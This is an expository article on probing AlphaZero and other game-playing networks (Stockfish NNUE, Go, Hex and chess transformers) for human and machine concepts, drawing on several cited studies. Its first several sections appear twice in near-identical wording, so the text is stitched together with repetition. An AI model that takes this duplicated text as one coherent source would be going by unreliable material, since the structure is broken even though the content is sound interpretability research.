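# Human concepts and a game agent's own concepts: what probing AlphaZero and similar networks shows

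## Game-playing networks, probes and the question of whose concepts they use

Concept probing tests what information a neural network carries about its inputs. Researchers pick a property that people already have a name for, label many inputs with it, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers inside the network. Much of this work studies image classifiers and language models, which learn from pictures and texts that people produced, so it is not very surprising to find human categories in them. Game agents, programs that choose moves in a game, can learn without such material. AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, yet probes still recover human concepts from its network. It is an open question whether the agent itself has these concepts or whether researchers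 are attributing their own concepts to it.

Chess players use "king safety" to mean how well a king is protected from attack, and the programmers of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, turned the concept into a formula. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) computed Stockfish's king-safety score for positions from a database of human games and trained probes to estimate that score from AlphaZero's network. The probes' accuracy rose sharply at about 32,000 steps into AlphaZero's training, which used no human games.

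*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint of the same study, lists the terms in Stockfish's king-safety score. They include the number and type of pieces that attack squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter, the number of pawns nearby, and a penalty for standing on a side of the board without pawns. Players' notion of a safe king is looser than this, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no grandmaster's assessment of a position is equivalent to Stockfish's. The probe compares Stockfish's formula with a pattern in AlphaZero's network, so it doesn't measure how well the formula captures what players mean by a safe king.

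After training, a weighted sum of the numbers in one part of the network predicts Stockfish's king-safety score on new positions much better than it did before. The claim that AlphaZero understands king safety goes much further, and how much further depends on how AlphaZero works, what a probe does, and what "concept" means.

### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates a single position with a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both.

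For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid with one number per square. Twelve planes mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on an occupied square and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The remaining seven give the colour of the player to move, the move count, the castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move draw. No plane marks attacked squares or exposed kings, so the network has to compute anything it encodes about king safety from where the pieces are.

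In the version of AlphaZero's network that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input passes through twenty layers. Each layer outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, called the network's *activations* for that position at that layer. Each layer adds a correction to the activations of the layer before, so information can pass through the network unchanged or build up gradually. The basic operation combines each square only with its immediate neighbours, so the network needs several layers to work out a bishop's influence along a long diagonal.

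After the last layer the network splits into two outputs:

- The *policy* output is a probability for each possible move, over 4,672 move slots. The program sets illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.
- The *value* output is one number between −1 and +1, an estimate of the expected result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining its network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that simulates possible continuations from the current position one at a time. At each step, the search favours moves that the policy output rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of each line, and the search averages these values back along the path. After 800 simulations (the number used in training), the search turns its visit counts into a new probability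 distribution over moves, from which AlphaZero selects its move. The search is selective, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so much of AlphaZero's strength must come from the network's evaluations.

Training starts from a network with random parameters, which plays roughly random chess against itself. Each finished game supplies a result $z$ for every position in it, and each search supplies a distribution $\pi$ over moves. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

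$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises a value output $v$ that differs from the game's actual result. The middle term penalises a policy output $\mathbf{p}$ that differs from the search's move probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters small. The search looks ahead and the policy output does not, so the network is always learning to predict the choices of a slightly better player. The improved network then plays the next games. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this training for 700,000 steps and 44 million games, and the resulting system lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish.

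AlphaZero does use some human knowledge, namely the rules, an input format that matches the grid of the board, a typical number of legal moves (which sets how much random exploration the search does) and a cap on the length of games. Silver and colleagues report that it used no other domain knowledge. The formula above has no terms for kings, attacks or pawn shelters, and it doesn't reward resemblance to human play. If the network learns to encode something like king safety, it must be because doing so helps to predict results and search outcomes, or because it comes along with something else that helps.

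McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's network without its search. The policy output they studied is a starting preference among moves, which the search may override, so their findings about the network do not necessarily apply to the full player that beat Stockfish.

### What a probe is

To build a probe for king safety, a researcher has Stockfish compute a king safety score for each position in a large set. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions for training. The researcher then runs the same positions through AlphaZero's network, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The probe multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a weight and adds up the products. Training finds the weights that bring this sum closest to Stockfish's score, under a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The researcher then tests the probe on positions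 not used in training.

For a graded property like king safety, the usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the coefficient of determination, $r^2$. It is 1 if the probe predicts every value exactly and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no properties, such as whether the player is in check, the measure is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

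The probe is deliberately simple because a large, flexible model might learn to work out king safety from any accurate record of where the pieces stand, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero. A weighted sum is much less able to do this. Its weights also define a direction in a space with 16,384 dimensions, where each activation is a coordinate and each chess position is a point. Positions further along that direction get a higher predicted score. Researchers call the direction a *concept vector* when they take it to stand for a concept.

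A probe that accurately predicts Stockfish's king safety score shows that the network has put this information into a form from which a very simple model can extract it. The network can't have added the information, because the score is a function of the position and the input planes already determine it. McGrath and colleagues compare the situation to a scrambled or encrypted image, which holds the same information as the original but is much harder to use.

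### Three uses of the word "concept"

The literature on AlphaZero uses "concept" in two senses, and philosophers commonly use it in a third. Arguments about whose concepts the network has can go wrong by confusing these senses.

McGrath and colleagues call any user-defined function from positions to numbers a concept. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Another example is Stockfish's king-safety score. Because a computer can calculate every such function, the researchers could use one method to test Stockfish's evaluation functions and 116 properties that they coded themselves. The definition also allows arbitrary functions, such as one that counts the pieces on light squares and subtracts the move number. As a control, the researchers trained probes on a "random concept", a random number attached to each position. A concept in this sense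 exists whatever the network does, so probing can only test how well the activations predict it, not whether AlphaZero *has* it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task and includes nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to recognise beaks on birds. To make the definition testable, they require that one agent can teach the concept to another and that the second agent then does better. They represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activation space, and such a concept need not have a name or come from a human. They write H for the human vocabulary, M for the machine vocabulary, and M−H for what only machines have. They looked for M−H concepts that four chess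 grandmasters could learn from examples.

This second sense is much more demanding. The light-square function above would not qualify, since knowing its value helps nobody play better. Stockfish's king safety might qualify, but a probe alone could not show that, because a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it helps anyone play.

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) reserves the word "concept" for the freely recombinable parts of the thoughts people have when they deliberate. A player with the concepts *king* and *safe* can think that the king is safe, that the queen is safe, that the king was safe two moves ago, or that it would be safe if the rook stayed at home. These thoughts reuse the same concepts, and each can be a step in reasoning towards another. Only a combination of concepts can be true or false. Shea distinguishes this ability from sorting things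 into categories. Speakers of a language hear sounds as one phoneme or another, which must involve some internal representation, but a person can do this without being able to think about phonemes.

By this standard, a probe for king safety does not come close to showing that AlphaZero has the concept. At most it shows something like the sorting. Tree search seems to me to resemble deliberation only to a limited extent. It does work through possible futures before a move, and Shea puts such offline thinking at the centre of his account, but the search handles whole positions and moves with numbers attached. Nothing in the published design is a part with the meaning *safe* that the search could take from one position and combine with something else.

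## Game-playing networks, probes and the question of whose concepts they use

Researchers use concept probing to find out what information a neural network carries about its inputs. They label many inputs according to a property that people already have a name for, then train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers inside the network. Much of this work concerns image classifiers and language models, which learn from pictures and texts that people produced, so it is not very surprising to find human concepts in them. Game agents, which are programs that choose moves in a game, can learn without any such material. AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, yet probes still recover human concepts from its network. It is an open question whether the agent itself has these concepts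 or whether researchers are attributing their own concepts to it.

King safety, for example, is chess players' term for how exposed a king is to attack, and the programmers of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, turned it into a formula. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, computed Stockfish's king-safety score for positions from a database of human games and trained probes to estimate that score from AlphaZero's network. The probes' accuracy rose sharply about 32,000 steps into AlphaZero's training, which used no human games.

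*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint of the same study, lists the terms in Stockfish's king-safety score. They include the number and type of pieces that attack squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter, the number of pawns nearby, and a penalty for standing on a side of the board without pawns. Players' notion of a safe king is looser, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no grandmaster's assessment of a position is equivalent to Stockfish's. The probe compares Stockfish's formula with a pattern in AlphaZero's network, and doesn't test how well the formula captures what players mean by a safe king.

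After training, a weighted sum of the numbers in one part of the network predicts Stockfish's king-safety score on new positions much better than it did before. The claim that AlphaZero understands king safety goes much further. How much further depends on how AlphaZero works, what a probe does, and what "concept" means.

### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network that evaluates a single position and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

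For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers with one number per square. Twelve planes mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on an occupied square and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The remaining seven give the colour of the player to move, the move count, the castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move draw. No plane marks attacked squares or an exposed king, so the network has to compute anything it encodes about king safety from where the pieces are.

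In the version of AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input passes through twenty layers, and each layer outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. These are the network's *activations* for that position at that layer. Each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's activations, so information can travel through the network unchanged or build up gradually. The basic operation combines each square only with its immediate neighbours, so it takes several layers to work out a bishop's influence along a long diagonal.

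After the last layer the network splits into two outputs:

- The *policy* output is a probability for each possible move, over 4,672 move slots. The program sets illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.
- The *value* output is one number between −1 and +1, an estimate of the expected result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations from the current position one at a time. At each step, the search favours moves that the policy output rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of each line, and the search averages these values back along the path. After a set number of simulations (800 in training), the search converts its visit counts into a new probability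 distribution over moves, which AlphaZero uses to choose its move. The search is selective, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of AlphaZero's strength must come from the network's evaluations.

Training starts from a network with random parameters, which plays roughly random chess against itself. Each finished game supplies a result $z$ for every position in it, and each search supplies a distribution $\pi$ over moves. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

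$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The squared term penalises a value output $v$ that differs from the game's actual result. The logarithmic term penalises a policy output $\mathbf{p}$ that differs from the search's move probabilities, and the term in $\theta$ keeps the parameters small. Since the search looks ahead and the policy output comes from a single pass through the network, training moves the network towards the choices of a slightly better player. The improved network then plays the next games. In chess, Silver and colleagues trained a network this way for 700,000 steps and 44 million games, and it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

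Silver and colleagues report that the only domain knowledge they gave AlphaZero was the rules, an input format that matches the grid of the board, a typical number of legal moves (which sets how much random exploration the search does) and a cap on the length of games. The formula above has no terms for kings, attacks or pawn shelters, and it does not reward resemblance to human play. If the network encodes something like king safety, that is probably because doing so helps to predict results and search outcomes, or because it comes along with something else that helps.

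McGrath and colleagues examined only AlphaZero's network, not its search. The policy output they studied is an initial preference among moves, which the search may overrule, so findings about the network do not necessarily apply to the full system that beat Stockfish.

### What a probe is

To build a probe for king safety, a researcher has Stockfish score king safety in a large set of positions (McGrath and colleagues used 100,000). The researcher then runs the same positions through AlphaZero's network, keeping its parameters fixed, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The probe multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a weight and adds up the products. Training finds the weights that bring this sum closest to Stockfish's score, under a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The researcher then tests the probe on positions not used in training.

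For a graded property like king safety, the usual score for a probe is the coefficient of determination, $r^2$. A probe that predicts every value exactly scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no properties, such as whether the player is in check, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing gets 0.

The probe is deliberately simple. A large, flexible model might learn to work out king safety for itself from any accurate record of where the pieces stand, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. A weighted sum is much less able to do that. Its weights also define a direction in a space whose coordinates are the 16,384 activations. Each chess position is a point in this space, and the probe predicts higher scores for positions further along the direction. A direction that researchers use to represent a concept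 is called a *concept vector*.

Stockfish's king safety score is a function of the position, so the input planes already determine it. The network can rearrange that information but can't add to it. McGrath and colleagues compare the situation to an image with its pixels scrambled, which holds the same information as the original but is much harder to use. A probe's success therefore shows that the network has put information about king safety into a form that a very simple model can extract.

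### Three uses of the word "concept"

Researchers who study AlphaZero use "concept" in two different senses, and philosophers often use it in a third. Arguments about whose concepts the network has can go wrong if they switch between these senses.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any user-defined function from positions to numbers. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Stockfish's king-safety score is another. Because a computer can calculate every such concept, the researchers could test Stockfish's evaluation functions and 116 properties of their own by the same method. The definition is so broad that a function that counts the pieces on light squares and subtracts the move number would also qualify. As a control, the researchers trained probes on a "random concept", a random number attached to each position. Under this definition,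 a concept exists independently of the network, so it makes little sense to ask whether AlphaZero *has* one, only how well its activations predict the function's value.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task, with anything irrelevant removed. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to recognise beaks on birds. To make the definition testable, they require that one agent can teach the concept to another, who then does better. They represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activation space, so a concept needs no name and no human author. They use M−H for the concepts that machines have and humans lack, and they looked for M−H concepts that four chess grandmasters could learn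 from examples.

This definition is more demanding because it requires a concept to be useful. The light-square function would fail it, since knowing its value doesn't help anyone play better. Stockfish's king safety might pass, but a probe alone could not show that, because it measures whether information is available, not whether it helps anyone play.

In *Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Shea (2024) uses "concept" only for the freely recombinable parts of the thoughts people have when they deliberate. A player with the concepts *king* and *safe* can think that the king is safe, that the queen is safe, or that the king would be safe if the rook stayed at home. These thoughts share parts, and each can be a step in reasoning towards another. Only a combination of concepts can be true or false. Shea distinguishes the ability to think with concepts from the ability to sort things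 into categories. Speakers of a language must have some internal representation that sorts sounds into phonemes, but they can hear phonemes without being able to think about them.

By this standard, a probe for king safety falls far short of showing that AlphaZero has the concept. It shows at most that the network does something like sorting positions by king safety. AlphaZero's tree search handles whole positions and moves with numbers attached, and nothing in the published design is a part meaning *safe* that the search could take from one position and combine with something else. The published design therefore gives no reason to think the search meets the standard, even if working through possible futures before a move resembles deliberation, the kind of offline thinking Shea puts at the centre of his account.

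A *human concept* is a property of positions that players already name or that an engine designer has coded. King safety meets both criteria. The *agent's own vocabulary* is the set of distinctions between positions that its network makes and uses, whether or not people have words for them. A *machine-only concept* is a distinction in that vocabulary that people do not yet have. Schut and colleagues label these concepts M−H.

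### Drawing a distinction, using it, and what it is about

With the terms in place, the question of whose concepts the network uses comes apart into three.

When a probe for king safety scores well, the network's activations might distinguish between positions much as Stockfish's formula does. They might instead track something cruder, such as how many enemy pieces stand on the king's side of the board, which agrees with the formula in most ordinary games but not in unusual ones. McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe cannot tell a concept from something else that varies along with it.

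A network uses a distinction if removing it from the activations would change the move probabilities or the expected result. A layer can encode information that doesn't affect later layers or the output, so a network could encode king safety very accurately and still choose its moves on other grounds.

Philosophers call what an internal state is about, or what it represents as being the case, its *content*. The position of a fuel gauge's needle goes with the amount of fuel in the tank, but also with the voltage in a wire and the weight of the car. Everyone takes the needle to be about the fuel, and the people who built and read the gauge settle the matter. Nobody designed AlphaZero's activations to stand for anything. Suppose a pattern in them rises when enemy pieces gather near the king, when a mating attack is likely to succeed and when the player is likely to lose. Either something makes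 the pattern about one of these and not the others, or it is about none of them in particular. Shea sets aside the question of what fixes the content of human concepts, on the grounds that one should first understand how conceptual thinking works.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an experimenter could prove that a direction in activation space drives the value output and still be unsure whether "king safety" is the right name for it.

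Philosophers disagree about what an agent's internal states represent. One of the two most relevant views is that this is indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles which of several properties a state represents. If those properties occur together in every board position the agent meets, its training and behaviour fit each of them equally well, and the label "king safety" reflects a choice by the person who built the probe.

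The rival position is that the distinctions useful to an agent determine its concepts. Its defenders can draw on success semantics, the theory that a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. They can then argue that an internal state that helps AlphaZero win is about whatever must be true for the moves based on it to work.

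## Probing chess, Go and Hex networks for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for more than a hundred concepts in AlphaZero, such as king safety, and coded 116 of them themselves. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's twenty layers, and repeated this on copies of the network saved at different points in training. For each concept, they then plotted the probes' scores by layer and training step. These what–when–where plots show when in training and how deep in the network a probe can extract the concept. Other researchers have applied similar probes to Stockfish's neural network, to agents that play Go and Hex, and to a chess network that plays without search.

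### One probe for each concept, layer and stage of training

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which scores positions with a hand-written formula. The formula adds up sub-scores for material (the value of the pieces), imbalance (bonuses for particular combinations of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), space and each type of piece. For each sub-score, McGrath and colleagues took White's value minus Black's, adjusted for the phase of the game. They also probed for the total. The concepts they coded themselves are more specific, such as whether a piece is pinned, whether both sides contest an open file, and features of the pawn structure.

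The researchers picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They calculated the concepts and the network's activations for every position, deleted duplicates, and sampled 100,000 positions for training the probes, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They used the same human positions for every saved copy of the network, so a change in a probe's accuracy as the network trained cannot come from a change in the kind of games AlphaZero played.

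Let $\mathbf{z}_n$ be the activations at some layer for position $n$, and $c_n$ the value of the concept there. Training the probe means finding the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b| .$$

The first part is the average squared error, and the rest is the penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The tuning positions determine the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. For yes-or-no concepts, a function converts the probe's weighted sum into a probability.

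For graded concepts, with predictions $\hat{c}_m$ on the test positions and an average value $\bar{c}$, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2} .$$

An $r^2$ of 0.75 therefore means that the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of the errors from always guessing the average.

A high score is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the grids contain two. Layer zero is the network's input, so its score measures how well a weighted sum of the input predicts the property. Training step zero is a network with random parameters. This baseline is needed because even a random network spreads the input over many more numbers, which can make a property easier for a weighted sum to predict. Probes trained on random labels gave a third baseline, and they scored zero at every layer and training step.

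### What the probes could and could not read

The probes predicted Stockfish's total score well. Early in training, $r^2$ was very low. It began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten layers of the network.

Many other concepts followed the same course. Accuracy was low at the input, and low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose steeply over the first ten or so layers and then flattened out. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network finishes computing these concepts fairly early, and that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list. An exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Accuracy for this concept rose through the whole network, which suggests that the network itself looks ahead to some extent, in addition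 to the search.

A second training run from a different random start produced very similar grids, but networks with similar concepts still played differently. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to the move 3…Nf6, and the other two gave more than 85% to 3…a6. Human experts consider the two moves about equally good.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's parameters, so outsiders cannot repeat the probing on that network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, probed another self-taught chess agent during its training.

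McGrath and colleagues used the concept scores to predict AlphaZero's value output, its estimate of who is winning. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the pieces' conventional values after 128,000 training steps. When they used six of Stockfish's sub-scores instead, the weights for material and space differed clearly from zero by step 2,000. Those for king safety, threats and mobility differed clearly from zero only after 8,000 steps, and they grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards, when the probes' accuracy also jumped. This timing hints that the network uses these concepts to judge positions, but the method correlates two quantities calculated from the same position and does not trace how the network computes its output.

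Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, also compared games between saved copies of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 64,000 won 79 of 100 games against the copy from step 32,000 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was that the later copy better understood king safety in imbalanced positions.

The probes predicted some concepts poorly. A few had accuracy near zero throughout the grid, and others, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, had low accuracy even at their best. Concepts about pawns make up a disproportionate share of these failures. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights is partly responsible, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so the probe needs more weights to track them.

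They also give a hypothetical example of how a probe can fail even when the network has the information. Suppose one part of the network marks the square of any queen that can be captured. A probe limited to a few weights would cover only the squares where queens are most often vulnerable. It would miss the others and get a mediocre score, even though the network had computed the concept perfectly. A low score could therefore mean either that the network lacks the information or that it stores the information in a form that suits the probe badly.

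Probe accuracy for threats, material and imbalance peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell steeply. The probes could not predict imbalance from the last layer at all. The network may use these quantities in a later calculation and then discard them, or it may re-encode them in a way that no weighted sum can extract.

The network may plausibly discard imbalance, which had almost no weight in predicting the value output. Discarding can't fully explain the result for material, which predicts the value output strongly. The network computes that output from its last layer, so the last layer must still carry information about material, though not in the form of Stockfish's score. This fits an earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games, which suggested that it values material differently from Stockfish 8.

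### Where the network and the formula disagree

Most probes were imperfect, and McGrath and colleagues looked for a pattern in their errors. They took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network and examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about fifteen in total. In twelve of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen.

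They attribute this to a difference in how the two engines divide the work between evaluation and search. Stockfish's search looks further ahead while pieces are being exchanged, so its formula doesn't need to allow for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange and use the network to evaluate the position, so the network's evaluation has to allow for the capture. The probe was trained to imitate the formula, but the activations it reads seem to take the coming capture into account.

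McGrath and colleagues say that such errors may point to a "difference of opinion". I think that phrase is slightly misleading, because Stockfish as a whole, with its search, would also count the queen as lost. The network's evaluation differs only from the component of Stockfish that the researchers used to define the concept. They offer the explanation as a hypothesis, and they expect that in many other cases a large error means the probe failed. However, they did not have to search for this example, which came from the first combination of concept, layer and saved copy that they tried.

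Researchers can study this kind of disagreement within a single engine, Stockfish. Since version 12, it has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network, NNUE, instead of the hand-written formula, and it plays much better with the network. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the two in version 14.1, using 100,000 positions generated by Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network engine. They probed NNUE at its input and after its first hidden layer, but no deeper, because the network then splits into eight branches and uses one of them depending on the number of pieces on the board.

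Every concept was easier to predict after the first layer than from the input. The largest reported gain was for "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win. Its accuracy more than quadrupled, while accuracy for space barely changed. King safety and threats matched the network poorly.

The network's final evaluations also differed a great deal from the formula's. A weighted sum of the formula's concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson then estimated how much each concept contributes to predicting the formula's evaluations and the network's, averaging over all combinations of the other concepts. King safety contributed 0.086 to the $r^2$ for the formula and only 0.019 for the network.

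Pálsson and Björnsson argue that NNUE must have some grasp of king safety and has found a better way to assess it than the formula. They base this on positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, whereas the network judged the attacker's prospects more realistically.

This argument rests on an inspection of selected positions, and the network's greater overall strength could have other causes. But it shows that a low probe score is ambiguous, because the network might lack the concept or the engine's designers might have written a poor formula for it.

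### Labels from players' own words

If formulas only imperfectly capture what players mean, researchers can instead take labels from what players write. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, did this for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

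For each position, they recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms appeared in the comment, such as *atari* (a threat to capture on the next move) or *joseki* (a standard local sequence of moves). They added 60 ordinary words as controls. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

They then trained probes on two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. They scored the probes by ROC AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher number to a random position whose comment contains the word than to one whose comment does not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

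The Go terms were significantly more predictable than the control words. *Pincer*, an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, scored 0.91 on both networks, and *joseki* scored 0.87 on both. *Atari* scored only 0.69 on the imitation network and 0.73 on ELF OpenGo, and *force* scored 0.58 on both. Words with everyday meanings, like *up*, were among the hardest to predict.

These labels are noisy. Reviewers mention things that never happened in the game, and they leave out an atari that both players can see. A probe for *atari* therefore predicts when a reviewer would mention it, which depends on both the board and what the reviewer thinks is worth teaching. This probably explains much of why the comment-based probes averaged 0.68 and 0.70 on the two networks, while the probes for the four rule-based patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98.

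The rule-based patterns were easiest to read from the early layers of both networks, and the words from the comments were easiest to read from the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues think this suggests that the comments describe more abstract features of a position, which are hard to capture with rules.

The scores for the two networks were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 across words. This is weaker evidence than it appears that learning from recorded games and learning from self-play lead to much the same concepts, because some words may be easier to predict than others, whatever the network. For example, *fuseki* means the opening of the game, so any network that keeps track of how full the board is should do well on it. Training does contribute something, because the imitation network scored much higher than an untrained network of the same design.

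### Encoding a concept and acting on it

None of these probes test whether an agent acts on what its network encodes. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both what a network encodes and whether the agent uses it in Hex, where players take turns filling six-sided cells and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training.

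The nine Hex concepts are patterns that guides to the game teach. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Other patterns help the player avoid bad moves. For example, a dead cell can't affect the result no matter who fills it, so filling it wastes a move.

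The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces, and for the negative examples they scattered the pattern's pieces. They also trained control probes on the same boards with the cells shuffled in one fixed way. The shuffled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The reported score, called selectivity, is the probe's accuracy minus the control's.

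The probes accurately detected two patterns called ladders, but so did the controls, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and can take fewer forms. Without this correction, the probes' raw accuracy on ladders would have looked like a success.

The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept, on which the agent had to use the pattern correctly or lose. In a bridge test, the opponent plays in one cell of the bridge, and the agent can win only by filling the other. The dead-cell tests measured whether the agent ever filled a dead cell as it played on.

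By the end of training, the agent could use all of the patterns that help to connect pieces. Its results on these tests began to improve about halfway through training, and the full agent with its search improved before the network's policy output did. The test results also improved before the probe results, with improvement defined as a 5% gain over the starting value. The researchers infer that the search discovers the patterns first, and that the network learns them as it is trained to predict the search's choices. If so, there is a period when the agent plays as if it had the concept of a bridge, although probes detect little of that concept in the network.

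The layers where probes best detected a bridge also depended on whether using it would win the game immediately. Probes detected a bridge best in the last layers when it was already linked to both edges, and so would win, but in the middle layers when it was not connected to the edges. Lovering and colleagues suggest that concepts that directly determine the next move may sit closer to the output. That could also help explain why some chess concepts fade from AlphaZero's later layers, although neither study tested this explanation.

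By both measures, the agent only partly learned the concept of dead cells. Probes detected them less well than other concepts, and even at the end of training the agent played pointless moves in 25% of the tests. People can prove that a cell is dead and find this useful to know, but the agent probably had little reason to learn it, because training rewards winning and a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided.

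An agent could pass most of the tests by following one general rule, to block the opponent's chain when it is about to win. The researchers reply that results differed between concepts, but they admit that the differences were small. They did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board causes the agent to misplay it there.

In chess, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) measured the usefulness of concepts more directly. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's network on data that excluded every position where a given concept was true, then measured how well each version played. The concepts included having the only queen, having the only pair of bishops and, as an example that should not matter, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. If probe accuracy indicated importance, excluding the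 concepts that were easiest to probe should have weakened play the most. They found linear probes "somewhat unreliable" as a guide to importance. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), describes the correlation between probing results and importance as only moderate.

### Chess from unfamiliar starting positions

Another test of a concept is whether it carries over to unusual positions. In Chess960, also known as Fischer Random Chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The rules and general principles are otherwise much the same, but memorised openings are of little use.

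Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), used Chess960 to study a chess network that Ruoss and colleagues built. The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters in 18 layers. It takes in the position as a string of characters and outputs move probabilities. It reaches grandmaster strength in standard chess without search, but in Chess960 its play drops to near amateur level.

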